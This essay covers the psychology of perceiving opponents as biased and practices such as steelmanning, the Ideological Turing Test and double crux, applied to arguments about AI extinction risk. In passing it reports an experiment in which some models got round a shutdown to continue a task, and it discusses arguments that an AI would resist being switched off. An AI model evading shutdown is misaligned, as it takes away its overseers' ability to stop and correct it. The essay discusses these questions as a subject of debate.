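Pointing out that Jensen Huang sells chips may be justified, but it may also make his admirers less willing to talk about regulation. Psychologists have studied how people come to see their opponents as biased or badly motivated, and how they then treat those opponents. The best-known experiments are about war, affirmative action, party politics and nanotechnology. Because the people and subjects were different, some of the findings are more likely than others to hold for AI researchers arguing about extinction.

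### Why opponents look biased

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described an attitude they called naive realism. *‘Social Re-presentation for…’* defines it as the belief that one sees things objectively, and that others will agree if they process the same information without bias. According to Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, a naive realist who meets disagreement explains it by assuming that the other person is ignorant, incapable, or unwilling to look at the matter fairly.

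In the AI dispute, ignorance and stupidity are often implausible explanations for disagreement. Bengio and LeCun disagree with each other, and both know far more about machine learning than nearly all their critics. Someone who thinks one of them is obviously wrong is therefore left to blame bias. Ballantyne rejected the argument that only bias can explain why a clever opponent disagrees with us, but naive realism helps explain why people find that argument convincing.

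People tend to see bias in others but not in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In their 2002 paper *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross reported three surveys in which people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or other travellers at an airport. The students in a seminar can't on average be less biased than the average student in it, so some of them must have been wrong. In the paper's final study, participants judged a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result to be biased, but saw no bias in their own equally self-serving explanations.

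Pronin, in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces this partly to introspection. People search their own minds for signs of bias, but bias tends to work unconsciously, so they find none and conclude they are being fair. They can't search an opponent's mind, so they judge him by outward signs such as who pays him.

Explaining a bias to people may not enable them to correct it. In one study in *I AM Being Fair*, the researchers got participants to favour people they liked, but the participants still said that liking had not influenced them. In another, participants failed to correct for this bias even after the researchers explained it and asked them to.

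Other psychologists have since reproduced the 2002 results in preregistered experiments, which are planned publicly before the data are collected. According to *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (2023), the blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures, and affects people in investing, medicine and law. AI researchers probably have it too. But the blind spot is mainly a reason for people to doubt their own fairness. Their opponents may still be biased, though Pronin says people tend to overestimate how much.

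One practical defence against bias, which Pronin recommends, is to limit exposure to information that might cause it. A reader of Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology* objected that a reasoned analysis should consider everything relevant. The advice and the objection don't conflict when anyone can check the argument. For example, a colleague could remove Russell's name from his algebra before passing it to a sceptic.

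### Selfishness, love and hate

In 2005 Glenn Reeder of Illinois State University and his colleagues published studies on the motives people attribute to those who disagree with them. According to the abstract, reprinted in part in Bakadesuyo's *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?*, opponents of the Iraq war saw more selfish motives behind it than its supporters did. In a press account quoted in Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?*, both camps saw ethics and principle behind their allies' views and narrow self-interest behind their opponents'. That makes it less likely that the war's opponents were simply more perceptive. Reeder's team found a similar pattern on other issues, including abortion and gay marriage, though mainly among people who were highly involved in the issue.

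Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, studied more bitter conflicts by asking people how much each side acted out of love for its own group and how much out of hatred for the other. In the American study, each participant rated only one political party, chosen at random. Israelis and Palestinians rated both sides' reasons for supporting violence.

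| Participants | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 | 0.23 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 | 0.50 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 | 0.24 |

The last column gives the size of the reversal between own side and other side, as a share of the variation in ratings left after removing the other effects in the analysis. All three values are large by the usual standards in psychology. But the Palestinians attributed only slightly more love than hate to their own side.

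Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not necessarily an error. Democrats and Republicans gave incompatible accounts of the same party, but the ratings don't show whose account was closer to the truth. People may be too kind about their own motives, too harsh about their opponents', or both.

In a further study of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hate than to love were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was −0.23, so the two measures shared about 5 per cent of their variation. The causation may also run the other way, since someone who doesn't want to negotiate has a reason to think the other side is full of hate.

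The most hopeful result came from an experiment with 331 Democrats and Republicans, in which Waytz and colleagues offered some participants money for accurate answers about the other party. Participants without the offer rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those with the offer rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. Each rating moved by about half a standard deviation. The offer also made people a little more optimistic about resolving the conflict and a little less inclined to see the other party's character as fixed, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

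It is less clear that the money changed what people believed about their opponents. According to Medical Xpress' *Studies suggest participants in group conflicts misunderstand opponent's motives* (2014), participants earned the reward when their answer matched the opponents' own average answer. They therefore had to predict how the opponents would describe themselves, which they could do without believing the description. The rise in optimism suggests that the exercise had some effect beyond the guesses. But in this experiment, the motives people attributed to the other party had almost no relation to their willingness to negotiate (correlation −0.05).

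Hughes and Stewart (2025) wrote in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* that nobody had yet replicated the asymmetry. They found it among 635 American partisans, then among another 641, and again three months later among 500 of the second group. The effect sizes were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.32, slightly above the original American figure. They did not preregister their studies. They also did not repeat the experiment with payment, so the asymmetry now has better support than the remedy.

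They also asked how threatened people felt by the other party, using 24 statements such as "the other party holds too many positions of power and responsibility in this country". People who felt more threatened attributed worse motives to the other party but no better ones to their own. Many people in the AI dispute feel threatened too, some by extinction and others by what they see as an attempt to monopolize the technology, so they may also think badly of each other. But Hughes and Stewart measured how threatened people felt without trying to change it, so they couldn't tell whether feeling threatened makes people think worse of their opponents or thinking badly of opponents makes people feel more threatened.

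Opponents in the AI dispute usually accuse each other of greed, vanity or fear, and rarely of hatred, so Reeder's question about selfish motives is closer to the AI case than the question about love and hate. His finding about involvement also suggests that people who argue publicly about AI risk are more prone to this bias than people who seldom think about it.

### From disagreement to a quarrel

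Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, propose a spiral in which two people who disagree each see the other as biased. This leads one of them to act aggressively, for example by attacking the other's credibility instead of listening. The other sees the aggression as a further sign of bias and responds in kind.

Kennedy and Pronin tested whether disagreement leads people to perceive bias, using a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. According to Psychology in Action, the more participants disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. They also varied how extreme her position was, and this made no significant difference, so participants weren't just treating extreme views as biased. But participants already had their own opinions about affirmative action, so the link between disagreement and perceived bias is a correlation.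 Someone who already distrusted university presidents, for example, might both disagree with her and think her biased.

The step from perceived bias to aggressive action has stronger support. Kennedy and Pronin found that perceived bias mediated the relation between disagreement and a conflict-escalating approach, meaning that disagreement went with aggression largely because people who disagreed also saw more bias. But this mediation analysis is correlational, and a person who already wants a fight may decide that the opponent is biased in order to justify it.

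The researchers then varied how biased an opponent seemed. Participants considered how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. Some read a psychological profile describing the senator as prone to biased judgement, while others read one describing the senator as relatively objective. Those who expected bias were more inclined to attack the senator's credibility and less inclined to listen carefully. Since only the profile varied, it must have caused the difference. However, participants were only saying what they would do, and people may behave better or worse with a real senator.

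Kennedy and Pronin also found in an experiment that participants viewed an opponent who used competitive tactics as more biased and unreasonable than one who cooperated. With the competitive opponent, they were less hopeful of settling the disagreement peacefully and more inclined to respond aggressively. This is probably the most useful finding for AI debates, because attacking someone's credibility is one of those tactics, so a person who accuses an opponent of bias should expect to look more biased.

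Hostility and perceived bias can each increase the other without causing a spiral. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra unit of hostility from one person makes the other perceive half a unit more bias, and each extra unit of perceived bias makes people half a unit more hostile. An attack of 1 unit then provokes a reply of 0.25, which provokes one of about 0.06, and the quarrel dies down. If both numbers were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the replies would grow to 1.44 and then to about 2.07. Researchers would have to follow real opponents through several rounds to learn which case is more realistic. Nearly all participants in the senator experiment preferred cooperation to competition overall, which suggests that many quarrels do die down.

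People may also become aggressive without thinking much about their opponent's bias. Rios, DeMarree and Statzer studied the feeling that one's attitude is correct. In two of their samples, people who felt this more strongly sent more competitive messages to a supposed partner with the opposite opinion. Three further studies manipulated the feeling and also found that people became more competitive. If that is right, a researcher who is certain about AI risk, in either direction, may pick fights even with opponents he considers honest.

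The quarrel of September 2026 resembled the spiral in some ways, since people on each side looked into the other's motives and funding. But one episode can't show that perceptions of bias drove the quarrel. Some of the people involved were also reporting facts about money that the public had reason to know.

*Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* found that partisans in debates over abortion and politics exaggerated how far their opponents' opinions differed from theirs, especially on values central to their own ideology. People worried about AI could easily underestimate sceptics' concern for safety in the same way, although Field's survey suggests that such concern is common.

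Spectators then pass their impressions on. In Lee (2014), partisan spectators passed an account of a dispute along a chain, each retelling the version they had received from the last person. The biases in their retellings helped to escalate the dispute. Such retellings may matter more for AI than the psychology of the original opponents, since millions of people saw posts about Coxon's resignation and very few of them had ever spoken to him.

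### Rude comments and receptive ones

The experiment closest in subject to AI risk comes from *The “Nasty Effect”*, in which Anderson, Brossard and colleagues studied how rude comments affect readers' views of an emerging technology, nanotechnology. According to the research group's summary, readers saw a neutral science news story with comments from other people. Uncivil comments widened the gap in perceived risk between supporters and opponents of the technology, and between more and less religious readers.

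*Toxic Talk* cites this experiment as evidence that incivility polarizes people mainly when they already hold strong opinions. It also cites research in which incivility made people think society was more polarized. If incivility has the same polarizing effect on opinions about AI, a rude comment under an article about extinction could make worried readers more worried and sceptical readers more sceptical, without giving either group any information about AI. That is a reason for forums to moderate comments. But nanotechnology in 2014 was much less familiar than AI is in 2026, and people who have argued about AI for years may pay less attention to a stranger's insults.

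In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues studied language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They built an algorithm to measure this receptiveness from a person's wording, then applied it to government executives discussing contentious policies. Executives whom either the algorithm or their partners rated as more receptive came across as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict how they came across. People seem to be poor judges of how open-minded they sound, much as they are poor judges of their own bias.

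In the same paper, Yeomans and colleagues report that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts during disputes received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. This is a correlation, and the receptive editors may have had milder disagreements. The researchers then turned the algorithm's findings into a "receptiveness recipe" for writers. Readers found messages from people who followed the recipe more persuasive, and were keener to work with those people in future.

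People can use receptive language without feeling warmly towards an opponent. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* recommends changing people's behaviour rather than their internal states, partly because researchers can observe and measure words. For example, a sceptic replying to Russell could first agree that the coffee robot would behave as Russell says, then explain why they think engineers would never build one.

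The sceptic in this example also has to get Russell's argument right. A writer could follow a recipe for receptive language and still attack a straw man, and readers who don't know the original argument might find the polite version more convincing than a rude one. The recipe could therefore help a bad argument as much as a good one.

A writer can also lose support by being courteous. *Reputational Costs of Receptiveness* (2024) is about when and why being receptive to opposing political views backfires. People who write about AI risk usually have allies among their readers, and some of them may see a generous reply to an opponent as weakness or disloyalty. A writer who depends on those allies for a job or donations has a reason to be less receptive in public than in private.

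### How AI debates differ

Two researchers arguing about a proof or an experiment can discuss the work itself, not just each other. Participants in the senator study had only a description of their opponent and a disagreement over policy. LeCun and Russell were sharp at times in their Facebook thread, but they kept returning to the robot and its safeguards. The experiments probably apply better to arguments about whether to trust an AI company, because listeners can check fewer of the claims.

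The AI dispute is also less neatly divided than American politics, and a researcher may have colleagues on both sides, which could make people less ready to treat disagreement as hostility from a rival group. But someone who believes that everyone's life is at stake may think it worth starting a quarrel to get people's attention, and the volunteers who filled in questionnaires had nothing comparable at stake.

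Researchers could test much of this directly. They could recruit people who are worried about AI and people who are not, give everyone on each side the same essay by an opponent, and describe its author at random as either financially independent or dependent on the AI industry. Participants would write replies, and people on the author's side would answer them. After several rounds, the researchers could measure whether the exchange had become more hostile and, more importantly, whether participants could still describe the essay's argument correctly.

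## Charity, steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test

Describing an opponent's argument well is harder than it sounds, partly because people do it with different aims. Suppose a sceptic says, "If an AI misbehaves, we'll just unplug it." A listener who follows the principle of charity asks what she most plausibly meant, and decides that she meant cutting the power to data centres. Someone attempting the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) tries to explain why she thinks this would work, and to do it so well that people who share her view would take him for one of them. Someone who steelmans her looks for the strongest argument that people will keep control of AI, which may not involve cutting the power.

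Charity is about what someone said, the Ideological Turing Test is about what they believe, and steelmanning is about whether their conclusion is right. People often confuse the three, and it is easy to do one well while doing another badly.

### Where the practices come from

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959. He imagined a man called Charles who says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boadicea, among other things. Most of what Charles says is true if he means Julius Caesar, and nearly all of it is false if he means Boadicea's husband, Prasutagus. Wilson's principle is to take "Caesar" to mean whichever person makes the most of Charles's statements true.

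W. V. Quine applied the idea to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). If a linguist's translation of an unknown language has its speakers asserting obvious absurdities, the translation is probably bad, because a mistranslation is more likely than such silliness.

Donald Davidson went further and argued that we can't understand anyone, including people we dislike, without charity. We can't tell what people's words mean without some idea of what they believe, and vice versa. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", a similar boat whose smaller mast stands in a different place. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can work out which only by assuming that he mostly sees and thinks as you do.

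This kind of charity requires less agreement than people in debates often think. To understand a man who says AI will kill us all, we have to assume he is right about many ordinary things, such as what a computer is, but we don't have to assume he is right about extinction. Charity does help us interpret his words. When an engineer says a model "wanted" to pass a test, she may be using the word as chess players do when they say a program wants to castle.

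The philosopher Daniel Dennett published a set of rules for critics in 2013 and credited them to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, quote the first of them. A critic should go through these steps in order:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
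2. List any points of agreement, especially ones that most people don't already share.
3. Mention anything you have learned from the other person.
4. Only then begin to criticize.

For example, someone worried about AI could begin a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by restating their view that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. She could agree that hospitals and factories take years to adopt new tools, and admit that she had assumed a clever enough system could get past any limit by redesigning itself. She could then argue that a persuasive system might talk people into removing the limits.

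Dennett's first step is close to steelmanning, since it calls for a better statement of the other person's position than their own. But the other person decides whether it is better, which makes it hard to attribute to them a view they don't hold. Rapoport himself, in 1960, also wanted debaters to look for the conditions under which an opponent's statement would be true.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) in a 2011 Econlib post answering Paul Krugman, who had said that his own side arrived at its views by paying attention while the other side was dogmatic. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human. Noahpinion's *against ideological turing test* (2014) quotes Caplan's design. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who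 wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

Caplan called the ability to pass such tests "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also thought that if someone can explain a position correctly and still disagrees with it, the position is less likely to be correct. That follows only if people who understand a position reject it more often when it is false, and it doesn't help us choose between two sides when both can pass.

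The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes an early attempt that went poorly. One difficulty was choosing which version of a view to imitate. A liberal posing as a libertarian can argue from natural rights, as Robert Nozick did, or from the good effects of free markets, as David Friedman does, and some libertarians will object to either choice. Someone posing as a person worried about AI must likewise choose between Yudkowsky's despair and Bengio's guarded hope, so it is easier to imitate a particular person than a movement.

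### Two claims and their versions

Here are two common claims, one from each side, with three versions of each. The wording is invented, and some people who make these claims would put them differently.

| Version | "Language models only predict text, so they cannot threaten us." | "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies." |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | Words on a screen never hurt anybody. | The next chatbot will wake up and murder us. |
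| One its holders would accept | A language model has learned to continue text that people wrote. When it writes that it wants something, it is imitating people who wanted things. It has no aims of its own, so it won't turn on us, though people may misuse it. | If anyone uses methods like today's to build AI far more capable than people, it will have goals that nobody chose. It will achieve them better without us, we won't be able to stop it, and everyone will die. |
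| Steelman | A model can act only through the tools and permissions that people give it, so people can stay safe by controlling its access. | Nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, and even a 10 per cent chance that it kills everyone justifies strict regulation. |

A critic can refute the straw man about words by mentioning blackmail letters, but this doesn't show that a model has aims. A better reply to the version its holders accept is that companies now reward models for completing tasks, as well as training them to predict text. In the experiment that Thorstad describes, some models got round a shutdown to continue a series of maths problems. A holder of the view could answer that people had set the problems, so the aim wasn't the model's own. The two could then discuss whether it matters whose aim it was, since Russell's coffee robot also has only the aim that people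 gave it.

The steelman is easier to defend, and it is true of a model whose output nobody acts on, but the speaker didn't say it. He thinks language models are safe because of what they are, whereas the steelman makes their safety depend on what people connect them to. The two views also lead to nearly opposite advice, since he sees no need for precautions against the model itself, while anyone who believes the steelman should want strict rules about access. A critic who shows that companies are careless about access has refuted the steelman without addressing the speaker's view.

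The steelman of the other claim also differs from the original. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die, while the steelman is that there is a 10 per cent chance of it. Evidence that people will probably manage to control superhuman AI would refute their claim but not the steelman. Their claim also supports a worldwide ban, while the steelman supports strict regulation. A sceptic may prefer the steelman because it is closer to what he already believes, and conclude that he and Yudkowsky nearly agree.

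In both cases the steelman is worth discussing, but it is a different claim from the original. The easiest way to notice the change is to ask what evidence would refute each version.

### Which should be normal?

Rob Bensinger, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized his view in the title of a 2022 post, *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*. He thinks people should organize most arguments around learning about the question, trying to pass each other's ITT, and looking for cruxes, the beliefs that, if changed, would change someone's mind about the question. He cares whether people can describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly, not whether they can imitate the opponent's jargon.

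Bensinger objects to the everyday use of the word "charity", not to Davidson's principle. People use it to mean both being friendly and having accurate beliefs about others, and these can conflict, since the friendliest reading of a remark may be wrong. Someone whose claim has an absurd consequence can also call the critic uncharitable and never explain what he did mean. Bensinger admits that the vagueness can be useful, because it lets people abandon a bad claim without embarrassment by saying they meant something better all along. He would still drop the word, but he keeps what he calls "non-uncharitableness", which means correcting for the tendency to think too badly of opponents. The experiments on motives suggest that most people need some such correction.

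Bensinger considers steelmanning useful for brainstorming. But what someone believes is a question of fact, and substituting a more sensible belief gives the wrong answer. He also quotes two people who dislike being steelmanned. Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that the improved versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and Yudkowsky said that steelmanning is usually weak-manning by comparison.

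Suppose a sceptic who has never heard of instrumental convergence tries to strengthen the claim that an AI would resist being switched off. He might suggest that it could pick up a fear of death from the human writing in its training data. He means to be generous, but his version is weaker than Russell's, which doesn't require the AI to fear anything.

Yudkowsky allows one cooperative use of steelmanning. The sceptic could say openly that his version of the argument is the most plausible one he can think of on his own assumptions. Or he could accept the conclusion for his own reason and ask whether that is enough to move on. Yudkowsky might well say no, because he expects even an AI with nothing human in it to resist, and the rest of his argument depends on that.

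Zack M. Davis, who writes on the same forum, replied in January 2024 that Bensinger had it backwards. The ITT measures how well you understand another person's view of the world, but Davis usually wants to learn about the world itself. He admits he couldn't pass for a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, but he already has strong reasons to doubt both and doesn't have time to study them. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass an ITT for his views before they criticize him, because he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes.

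Davis thinks that anyone who wants to learn will steelman. If a criticism of his work is faulty, but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he learns nothing by rebutting the faulty version. He compares this to programming, where he often accepts a colleague's suggested change to his code with alterations of his own, and nobody takes offence. He concedes that people sometimes make an argument worse while believing they are improving it, and he recommends the ITT as a remedy.

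The comparison with code also shows the weakness of his position. A programmer who misunderstands a suggestion will often find out when he runs the program. Nobody can test an argument about superintelligence that way, so a misunderstanding can last for years, as the one about "self-preservation" did. That is a good reason to check one's understanding first in the AI dispute, where people start from very different assumptions. But Davis is right that a critic who spots a false premise shouldn't have to master the author's whole outlook; she only has to make sure that the author uses the premise.

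Steelmanning can also reveal agreement. In the discussion of Bensinger's post, a commenter recalled arguing with a religious acquaintance for more than an hour about whether people can have free will if the future is determined. The acquaintance finally agreed that this must be possible in some sense, because God knows the future and people are still free. The acquaintance had objected mainly to the wording. An early steelman in religious terms, offered as a question, might have saved them most of the hour.

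The 2023 post *in favor of steelmanning* proposes a compromise, which is to try to understand people while talking to them and steelman them afterwards. The author imagines being sad and having a friend recommend getting a dog. An attempt to pass the friend's ITT might focus on how joyful dogs are, which wouldn't persuade the author. But the friend also said that a dog makes the house feel less empty, and thinking about this gives the author the idea of getting a cat. The post suggests that people whose ideas are steelmanned think of the result as "a fanfiction of your idea".

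Constructing a stronger version of someone's argument seems sensible, as long as nobody attributes the new version to that person. A commenter asked why anyone should invent a stronger version when they could look one up. In the AI dispute, one is usually available. Someone who has met the claim about text prediction only on social media would do better to read Narayanan and Kapoor than to make up a defence.

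### Condescension and undeserved credit

Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) calls the practice "disrespectful at best and condescending at worst", because it means telling people what the correct version of their own argument is. The writer asks why the other person should be there at all if you are going to choose the argument you respond to. This is a strong objection to steelmanning someone in conversation, but it is weaker when the argument's author is dead or thousands of people hold the view for different reasons.

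Benny Smith, on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that people sometimes steelman a claim in a tone that suggests its believers are too stupid or crazy to defend it themselves. He prefers to say that you are answering the argument you "agree with the most", which admits that you are not a perfect judge of which argument is strongest. This improves the tone, but it would probably take you further from what the other side believes, since the argument you agree with most will tend to be the one closest to your own opinions. Someone who replied to Smith thought the condescension was a fatal flaw in steelmanning. They preferred the Ideological Turing Test because it deals with the views of people who actually exist, whereas steelmanners tend to invent a person.

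Noah Smith, in *Against steelmanning*, adds that opponents of a view make poor advocates for it. He says that a neutral newspaper editor who wanted the best case for mass deportation would be wrong to hire him to write it. John Stuart Mill gave similar advice in *On Liberty*, urging readers to hear arguments from people who believe them. Smith also warns against "sanewashing", in which someone argues for a view they think is wrong, as a lawyer might, and makes it look more reasonable than it is.

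A generous summary can also become what *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls an "iron man", as Shapira's account of the airstrikes article did. If a minister says that we can always pull the plug on AI, a generous journalist might report that the minister favours equipment that would let regulators shut down data centres remotely. Readers would then conclude that the government has a plan, and anyone who said it didn't would seem unfair. The same summary would do no harm at a conference on whether remote shutdown could work, because attendees would be judging the idea and not the minister.

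Critics can also use steelmanning as a weapon. A commenter on *in favor of steelmanning* describes repairing an opponent's argument at each point where it breaks, then showing that it fails anyway. The commenter says this is neither very nice nor truth-seeking. But if the repairs are genuine, the audience still learns that the obvious ways of saving the argument don't work.

### Experiments with imitation

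Researchers have tested how well people can speak for their opponents, though on subjects other than AI. Econlib describes a 1972 study in which students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements that they expected the typical "hawk" and "dove" on campus to endorse. Students in each camp rejected more of the statements written for their side by opponents than of those written by fellow members. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans paid American partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the health insurance law. According to a summary in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, the partisans imitated the other side poorly.

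Brand and colleagues got more encouraging results in Britain. They asked 600 people for three reasons on each side of a question about veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Under a strict rule, an imitation passed if people who held the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. Under a relative rule, it passed if they rated it at least as highly as the average genuine argument, rounded to the nearest point.

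| Writers | Side they imitated | Passed, strict rule | Passed, relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Against Covid vaccines | For | 54% | 54% |
| For Covid vaccines | Against | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave | 44% | 66% |

The vegans' results differ so much because non-vegans rated even genuine arguments for not being vegan at only 4.49 on average, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan could therefore pass the relative test with an argument that left non-vegans indifferent.

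The researchers also made the imitations more convincing by editing them into the first person and removing insults. A remark about "idiots" who think a vaccine will make them magnetic, for example, became a plain statement of that belief. This was reasonable, because they wanted to know whether people understood the other side's reasons. But it means someone could pass the test after writing something no opponent would have accepted as a fair summary.

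People who passed tended to think better of their opponents, though the difference was often tiny. Among people asked about Brexit, 41 per cent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, against 38 per cent of those who failed. On veganism, 70 per cent of those who passed under the strict rule denied that their opponents were immoral, against 44 per cent of those who failed. Under the relative rule, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent. Non-vegans passed under the strict rule much more often than vegans, which may explain the large gap if they also thought better of vegans than vegans thought of them. People who said they often researched the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

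The American study in Experimental History was closer to Caplan's idea, because the readers had to spot the impostors. In 2019, researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to one of the parties, and half had to pretend to belong to the other party. The researchers promised a bonus to writers who convinced a majority of readers. Another 746 partisans judged 16 statements each and did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. The best of the researchers' first computer models classified about 70 per cent of the statements correctly, so the fake statements differed from the real ones in ways that people missed.

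A reader objected that this wasn't a true Turing test, because nobody could question the writers. Anyone can write "I am a Republican", and a paragraph may not be much harder. The objection would matter even more in the AI dispute. A sceptic could easily write a few alarming sentences that would pass for those of someone worried about AI, but would find it much harder to explain, under questioning, why a system with several goals would still resist being switched off. Americans also hear about the two parties all the time, whereas even most of Field's experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

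Imitating opponents may also change how people feel about them. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) asked 203 students to argue for either their own side or the other side of a divisive issue, such as abortion law. Some debated in an anonymous chat and others only wrote. Judges later decided who had argued better and who was pretending. Participants won only if they argued better and seemed sincere.

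Immediately after writing for the other side, students felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, by 0.45 standard deviations, but Gamba and colleagues could no longer detect the effect two to six weeks later. Among students who debated for the other side, the researchers could still detect an increase of about 0.37 standard deviations. Winning the debate made no difference. It is too early to conclude that debate works better, because the researchers ran all the debates before the writing sessions instead of randomly assigning students to one or the other. Only about 25 people wrote for the other side, so the researchers could easily have missed a lasting effect of writing.

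The students' own opinions also moved towards the side they had to defend, by 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.51 after debating, and some of the shift lasted. The researchers assigned sides at random, so people moved because they had argued for a position, whether or not it was right. That may be good for social peace, but it is a reason for caution when the aim is to find the truth. Someone who spends a week writing the best case for or against a worldwide ban on superintelligence should let the effect wear off before deciding what to believe.

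### Choosing a practice

The best way to settle whether people will keep control of AI is to steelman both answers, drawing where possible on the most capable people who hold them. What the sceptic meant by unplugging a computer doesn't matter for that purpose, but it does if she is a colleague, or a senator whose vote you want, because you then need to know what would change her mind. Charity is a good start, but you can find out more by describing her reasoning to her and asking what you have left out.

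A reviewer should both report a paper's argument accurately and try to strengthen it, while keeping the two separate. Suppose the paper argues that an AI would resist shutdown because it has a single goal. The reviewer should report that argument as written and object that real systems may have several goals. He can then add, as his own suggestion, that the AI might still resist shutdown if staying on served most of those goals. If he left this out, readers might reject a conclusion that could be true. If he presented it as the paper's own point, they would credit the paper with an argument it doesn't contain.

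Someone trying to persuade an audience can follow Rapoport's rules, but has to consider who is listening. People who know the opposing view will notice at once if he summarises it wrongly. If he tells an audience of Yudkowsky's admirers that they fear a 10 per cent risk, for example, they will stop listening before he reaches his first objection. People who don't know the view will rely on his summary, so it should include the weak parts as well as the strong ones.

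## Returning to the object level: from accusation to testable claim

Someone who can state an opponent's view correctly still has to find out whether it is true. In the dispute over AI, people often start with an accusation such as "AI risk is just hype", which is too vague for anyone to check. These steps turn it into something checkable:

1. Restate the remark until the person who made it accepts your version.
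2. Replace the loaded words with what they stand for.
3. Ask both sides what would change their minds.
4. Look for a belief on which both their conclusions depend.
5. Turn that belief into a forecast or an observation.
6. Treat any charge about motives as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The middle steps come from "double crux", a technique taught at reasoning workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). A double crux is a belief that two people disagree about and that both of their positions depend on. In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether pupils should wear uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks they don't. If each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about this, they can stop arguing and look at some schools.

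Duncan Sabien, in *Double Crux*, counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't otherwise. He also admits that the technique had not been formally studied.

### "AI risk is just hype"

Suppose Owen says this to Marta, who is worried about AI. She asks whether he means that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. He does, but he also means that AI won't cause a catastrophe in the next ten years. The two claims need different evidence, because a company can exaggerate the power of something that is dangerous anyway.

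They then have to agree on what their words mean. "Hype" can mean that a claim is false, that people are too excited about a true one, or that shares in AI companies are overpriced. Words for probability are just as ambiguous. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent of the CIA, who found in the 1950s that analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent by it. Owen and Marta decide that a catastrophe means AI killing at least a million people, and that a claim is hype if independent tests don't support it.

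The term "AGI" causes the same trouble. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" within a year as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that a company called HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025, and his forecast could be judged simply false because he defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could.

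Marta asks Owen what would change his mind. He thinks AI can do only short tasks under a person's guidance, so he would start to worry if a model took over a company's network by itself. Marta says that if no model could do this five years from now, she would think the danger much further off. This looks like a double crux. CFAR recommends checking by imagining each answer in turn. When Owen imagines reading that a model has done it, he finds that he would stop saying the companies exaggerate but still wouldn't expect a million deaths. They have found a crux for his claim about the companies and must keep looking for one for his claim about the deaths.

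There is already evidence about exaggeration. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the general public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, thought the alarm went well beyond the evidence. He pointed out that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 such flaws. Mythos had scored 83.1 per cent on a security benchmark against 66.6 for Opus, which he considered solid but incremental progress. He also cited an experiment in which eight cheap models all found a flaw whose discovery Anthropic had presented as an achievement.

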